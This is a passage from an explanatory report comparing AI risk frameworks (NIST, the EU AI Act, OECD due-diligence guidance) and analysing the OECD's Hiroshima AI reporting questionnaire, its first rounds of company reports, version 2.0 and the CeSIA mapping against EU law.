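Under NIST's framework, the risk assessment can include both the hours saved and the wrongful rejections. Possible responses to a risk include accepting it or transferring it to someone else, such as an insurer. The maker could therefore decide that the benefits justify the remaining gap and record its reasons, though it would still have to obey American discrimination law.

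The EU's risk assessment counts the rejections but does not treat saved time as a risk of any kind. The maker must reduce the danger to applicants to an acceptable level, which insurance would not do. The labelling workers fall outside the assessment because Article 9 covers harm from the system's use.

The OECD guidance also covers the workers. The maker has a business link to their poor conditions through the contractor, even though it did not cause them, and it should press the contractor to improve them. It need not end the contract immediately, because the OECD treats that as a last resort. In a similar example about images for detecting skin cancer, the OECD adds that a buyer who keeps purchasing and does nothing may eventually become a contributor to the harm.

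The maker would therefore have three documents called risk assessments, with overlapping evidence but different conclusions about what to do. It can reuse more of its work if it starts with the broadest assessment. One done under the OECD guidance should already contain most of the facts about applicants that the EU requires, but an EU assessment would contain nothing about the labelling workers. However, starting with the OECD guidance means the maker does more than any one of these laws may demand.

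These differences in the meaning of "risk" seem to come from the frameworks' different purposes. NIST's framework helps organisations weigh costs and benefits, the EU Act protects people in the EU from unsafe products, and the Guidelines make companies look at their supply chains. With a common definition, at least one of them would no longer fully serve its purpose.

Other differences are only in wording, and a crosswalk handles these well. In the OECD's AI Principles, deploying a system means making it available for use, which the software maker does. In the EU AI Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the supermarket chain. A contract that gives duties to "the deployer" could therefore bind the wrong company. The OECD explains the difference in a single note, which requires no change to any law.

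### Relying on another firm's checks

The guidance also suggests a way to avoid repeating work within a supply chain. A few companies, such as chip makers, developers of foundation models and very large online platforms, do business with many others and often face audits already. The OECD calls them "control points". If a customer confirms that a control point does its own due diligence, the customer has less reason to investigate every firm further up the chain.

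The maker of the hiring software could do this with the developer of the language model its product uses. It would gain some assurance about the model's security and training data, but would learn little about how its own software ranks women, because that depends on what it built on top of the model.

*Steering AI's Future* cites the gold trade as evidence that an industry can converge on one standard. Exchanges and trade bodies in London, Dubai, Istanbul and India all require firms to show that they apply the OECD's due diligence standards before they can trade. Because these bodies control access to the market, firms have a strong reason to follow a voluntary standard. No comparable bodies control the sale of AI software, but the OECD notes that corporate customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they choose suppliers. This could have a similar effect if enough customers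 asked for the same evidence.

### Shared definitions of AI systems and incidents

Convergence has gone furthest on the definition of an AI system. The OECD lists four documents that adopt its definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly:

- the EU AI Act
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics
- the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law

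NIST and the OECD word their definitions of an AI system differently. NIST published its framework in January 2023, before the OECD added "content" to its definition, so the framework drew on the 2019 version. The difference doesn't matter for hiring software, since a recommendation to interview someone is an output under either version.

A shared definition lets a firm keep one inventory of its AI systems for all four documents, but the documents categorize those systems differently. The EU classifies systems by whether they are high-risk, Korea by whether they are high-impact, and the Hiroshima Code covers only "advanced" systems.

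The OECD is trying to do something similar for accidents. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four types of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of labour and intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The gap between men and women is a hazard if the maker discovers it before selling its software, but an incident has occurred if employers have already unlawfully turned women away because of it.

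The OECD's 2025 paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing incidents, including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Countries can use the same criteria while keeping their own rules on who must report and what happens next. This could make reports comparable across borders even where deadlines differ.

The European Commission has moved towards the OECD's framework in its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident has four headings much like the OECD's, but it sets a higher threshold for most of them. Harm to property, for example, must be serious. A firm could describe an event once, using the OECD's criteria, but would then have to decide separately whether EU law required a report. California's and New York's frontier-model laws differ more from the framework. They focus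 on catastrophic risks and physical harm, so biased hiring software would not have to be reported under either.

### OECD Watch's criticism

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that spent two years campaigning for the guidance, called the final text disappointing but useful. It credits the OECD with applying all six steps to AI, including parts that many other laws and standards miss. It also welcomes that the guidance covers suppliers and users as well as developers, and that it emphasises consulting affected people at every step.

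Its main complaint is that the guidance does not list the many harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, with examples of each. The OECD says it left the range of risks open so that the text would not go out of date. The guidance has scattered examples, such as data centres that drain scarce local water and welfare software that wrongly cancels families' benefits. Still, a small firm without specialists would probably find a list easier to use, and the OECD could have updated one online.

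OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI. The OECD does advise firms to consider staying out of countries where they cannot respect human rights, and it names police and intelligence agencies among the users whose purposes a firm should examine. But it gives little advice on what a supplier should do when its customer is the government that writes the law.

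OECD Watch's third criticism bears most directly on interoperability. It argues that the guidance only implies that other frameworks are weak on consultation and remedy, when it should say so explicitly. The OECD writes that existing frameworks cover these subjects "less comprehensively", but it does not say which ones are weak. Readers have to infer this from the crosswalk for step 6, which omits the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, Korea's AI Basic Act and the Hiroshima Code.

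Even that inference is unreliable, because the Council of Europe's assessment method is also missing from the step 6 table, yet the OECD lists the method's provisions on "Access to Remedies" under step 3. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejected may also have rights under discrimination law, which the crosswalks do not cover.

For people harmed by AI, the guidance may matter most in complaints. Anyone can bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, which offers mediation and must publish a final statement but cannot order compensation. OECD Watch recommends that civil society groups cite the guidance in these cases, and the OECD expects the contact points to draw on it when deciding them.

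## One public questionnaire for companies in many jurisdictions

Since February 2025 the OECD has run a public questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of AI, called the Hiroshima reporting framework. It is often called HAIP, after the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of seven large democracies. A firm answers the questionnaire once, and customers, researchers and officials in any country can read the answers. The OECD's crosswalks also help firms that deal with several frameworks, by showing which provisions match, but the public does not see the resulting paperwork.

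### From the Hiroshima Code to the questionnaire

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That December the G7 adopted the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In March 2024 G7 ministers met in Trento and issued a declaration, quoted in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, that called for tools to monitor how organisations apply the code.

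The OECD drafted the questions and tried them out between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The framework opened on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has seven themes, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for new participants, matches to the code's actions:

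| Theme | What organisations describe | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How they classify and test for risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | Mitigation, data quality, privacy, cybersecurity | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting | Documents on what systems can and cannot do | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Governance and incident management | Internal policies, incident records, staff training | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
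| Content authentication and provenance | Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment | Work on AI safety and on reducing social risks | 1, 8 |
| Human and global interests | Projects in areas such as health, climate and education | 9 |

Action 10, on developing and adopting international technical standards, comes up under five of the seven themes.

Under the OECD's published eligibility rules, an organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or an Adherent. This excludes firms based in China. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the procedure. The organisation answers every question, attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and reports again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible place, that no answer is missing and that the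 links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full.

Organisations that also commit to the code appear with their logos under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove a firm that stops reporting, knowingly gives false information or acts against its own report. But the OECD does not check the content of reports, so a false one would probably be discovered only by an outsider.

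### How a shared report could cut costs

Business at OECD, which represents employers at the OECD, welcomed a common format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) because it makes firms' risk measures easier to compare. A buyer could read several suppliers' reports side by side without learning how each one organises its documents. A supplier could reuse evidence it already holds and refer customers to a single report. This would mainly lower information costs and some conformity assessment costs, two of the OECD's three costs of divergence.

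The report is also an extra document that no law requires, so it saves work only if someone accepts it in place of something else. Suppose the maker of the hiring software has 30 corporate customers, and each sends its own questionnaire about AI risks that takes 10 hours to answer, for a total of 300 hours. If the public report takes 80 hours to write and answers half of every customer's questions, the total falls to 230 hours. With only 10 customers, it rises from 100 hours to 130. On these invented figures, the report saves time only if the maker has more than 16 customers, which helps to explain why large firms dominated the first round.

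Regulators have not agreed to a similar exchange. The OECD states that taking part does not amount to compliance with, or equivalence to, any other framework.

### The first round of reports

The questionnaire's first version had 39 questions, which organisations answered in their own words. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The other five came out after the analysis.

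The participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several Japanese telecoms and electronics companies, and a preparatory school in Korea. The school qualified because the OECD's definition of "advanced" AI is hardly narrower than its definition of AI. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported, although all three are in the G7, and neither did Meta or xAI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had submitted a report.

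OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the main findings:

- Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods of evaluation. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.
- Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical markers.
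- Firms that sell to consumers published documents about their models, whereas firms that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.
- Several participants found that writing the report improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff.

These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves, and the reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 of them, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which a firm can change after its report is published.

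The wording of the questions contributed to this, because many asked only whether an organisation did something. A firm could truthfully answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data. Bogen and colleagues also found that most reports did not separate existing practices from planned ones. Firms described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some leading model developers had the staff to answer fully but gave less detail than smaller organisations and pointed readers to documents they had already published.

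### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version keeps the seven themes but changes some questions, and several now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD also simplified the form for small and medium-sized firms and added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

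Tick boxes make it possible to count companies' answers. A buyer comparing three suppliers of hiring software could see at once which report testing for bias. In the first version, one supplier might have written two pages on the subject, another linked to a policy and the third marked the question "not applicable". But the buyer would still need the test results to know whether the software passes country A's test or country B's.

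According to the OECD's November 2026 post *Inside AI risk management*, organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. Nine came from France, which had sent none in the first round and held the G7 presidency when the new version appeared. Seven came from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. Fifteen of the organisations were reporting for the first time, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The other 16 included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. There were still no reports from Italy or the United Kingdom.

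More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete the new form, and the OECD named 55 of them. By 19 November, when the OECD had published four more reports, only 20 of the 55 appeared on its list. Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and the French model developer Mistral AI had pledged but not reported. They can still report in time for the OECD's next analysis, which will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not submitted a new report for more than a year, which is a ground for removal from the HAIP Brand.

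Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor reported, but they do not reject all voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 both joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls. A promise to its own government may matter more to an American developer than a report to the OECD.

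The most detailed results so far concern agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post from 1 December 2026, counts 26 organisations among the 31 that build or deploy them:

| Reported practice | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| Agents addressed in risk management over the system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system as well as the model | 8 |

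The last row matters because an agent's risks depend on what it can access. The same model is more dangerous when it can access a company's payroll than when it can only draft emails. An assessment of the whole system covers the agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other software. One of the eight organisations that described such assessments has fewer than ten employees, so the practice does not require a large safety team.

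These figures would have been harder to get from the first version, but they measure only what organisations chose to report. Some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without having said so, and nobody has checked how well the eight do it.

### What the CeSIA mapping measures

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter reported in a post on the OECD's website that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU's rules cover, and that 58% "of these" align strongly or partly with EU requirements.

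Read literally, the 58% is a share of the 80%, so about 46 of every 100 questions would align at least partly with an EU requirement. Another 34 would touch on a matter the EU regulates without aligning closely, and 20 would fall outside EU law. The mapping counts strong and partial alignment together, so the share a firm could answer by copying from its EU files may be much smaller than 46%.

Ségerie and Salter conclude that a firm can use its EU paperwork to prepare a report, and that signatories of the EU code can reuse much of the same evidence. This is interoperability in the sense used here, but it saves work on a report that the firm did not have to write.

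CeSIA measured how much of the questionnaire EU law covers. The share of EU law that the questionnaire covers could be very different, so the mapping does not show that companies can reuse their answers to comply with EU law. For example, if a law had 200 requirements and a form asked about only 20 of them, the form would cover a tenth of the law even though everything on it came from the law.

A company could also answer the questionnaire truthfully and still break EU law. The maker of the hiring software could report that it assesses the risk of bias, yet violate Article 9 of the AI Act by doing too little to reduce it. A developer could describe a good procedure for handling incidents and then miss the EU's two-day deadline. The penalties differ as well. The OECD can remove a company's logo from a web page. The European Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models,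 have the models evaluated and fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* notes.

CeSIA, which Ségerie has led, campaigns for strict enforcement of the AI Act. It has an interest in the result because the Act looks less burdensome if EU paperwork is useful internationally. That is no reason to doubt the percentages, but reviewers could disagree about what counts as "partial" alignment.

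### Criticism and defence of voluntary reporting

The main criticisms are that reporting is voluntary, organisations describe themselves, and they face little penalty for a vague or flattering account. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers and companies could come to see the reports as one more compliance task or a public relations exercise. They still support the framework, which they think can help companies learn from one another, give business customers better information and move governments towards shared standards. Bogen and colleagues are from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. They do not sell AI products, but they include a former US ambassador to the OECD.

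In a post on its website about the first round, the OECD presents the reports as good-faith contributions towards openness, not as proof of good conduct, and argues that transparency is becoming normal practice. But the OECD runs the framework and has a reason to want it to grow, and 35 reports under version 2.0 are weak evidence of a new norm. Its claim about benefits inside companies is more convincing, because writing a report can force a firm to decide who is responsible for a risk, even if few outsiders read it.

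Participating firms also defend the framework. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues that differing definitions of risk and transparency create compliance problems and that companies need a common language. Salesforce helped develop version 2.0 and sells AI agents to other businesses, so it gains if customers trust a report it has already written. The questionnaire gives firms common headings but does not change the legal definitions Goldman complains about.

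The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. According to Bogen and colleagues, participants opposed the researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports, arguing that a ranking would penalise honesty. If nobody verifies the answers, a firm that admits to a gap in its testing will score below one that hides the same gap. This is a real problem with rankings, even though firms with weak practices also have an obvious reason to avoid comparison.

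Independent checks would weaken that objection. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. They also suggest that governments and large customers consider good reports when awarding contracts. This would give firms a commercial reason to take part, but also to exaggerate, so buyers would need to ask for the audits too.

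Japan's ministry explains the purpose of each question and publishes common practices from the first round, which should help small firms without specialist staff. A smaller risk is that these firms could copy earlier participants' answers, making the reports more alike even if the firms' practices did not become so.

### The influence of EU law on company reports

The OECD's review of the first round found that organisations drew on the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act when they classified risks. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) describes the emphasis on EU legislation as a possible example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules outside Europe because they want access to the European market and find one procedure cheaper than several.

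Such references alone are not evidence of interoperability. If a software maker in Japan sorts all its products by the EU's risk categories, it has one internal system instead of two. But Japanese and American regulators have not agreed to accept that system, so the maker must still meet their requirements separately. Its customers in New York City, for example, would still need a bias audit.

The maker's approach is closer to harmonisation within one company, following the jurisdiction with the largest binding rulebook. This can reduce differences in practice without governments having to negotiate. But EU policymakers' choices, including their mistakes, then shape products for people who have no vote in the EU.

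The OECD has had some influence through its definition of an AI system. The overlap that CeSIA found may also have a simpler cause, since the EU takes part in the G7, and the Hiroshima Code covers many of the same risks as the EU's rules. Even so, the threat of losing access to the European market probably explains more of the firms' interest in EU law than the questionnaire does. Firms had to prepare for the AI Act whether or not they reported to the OECD.

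Future reports could help distinguish between the two explanations if organisations stated which rules they apply to products they do not sell in Europe. A firm that used EU categories only for its European products would merely be complying with the law. If it used them everywhere, and regulators elsewhere accepted the resulting documents, its EU work would reduce the work it had to do under other countries' rules.
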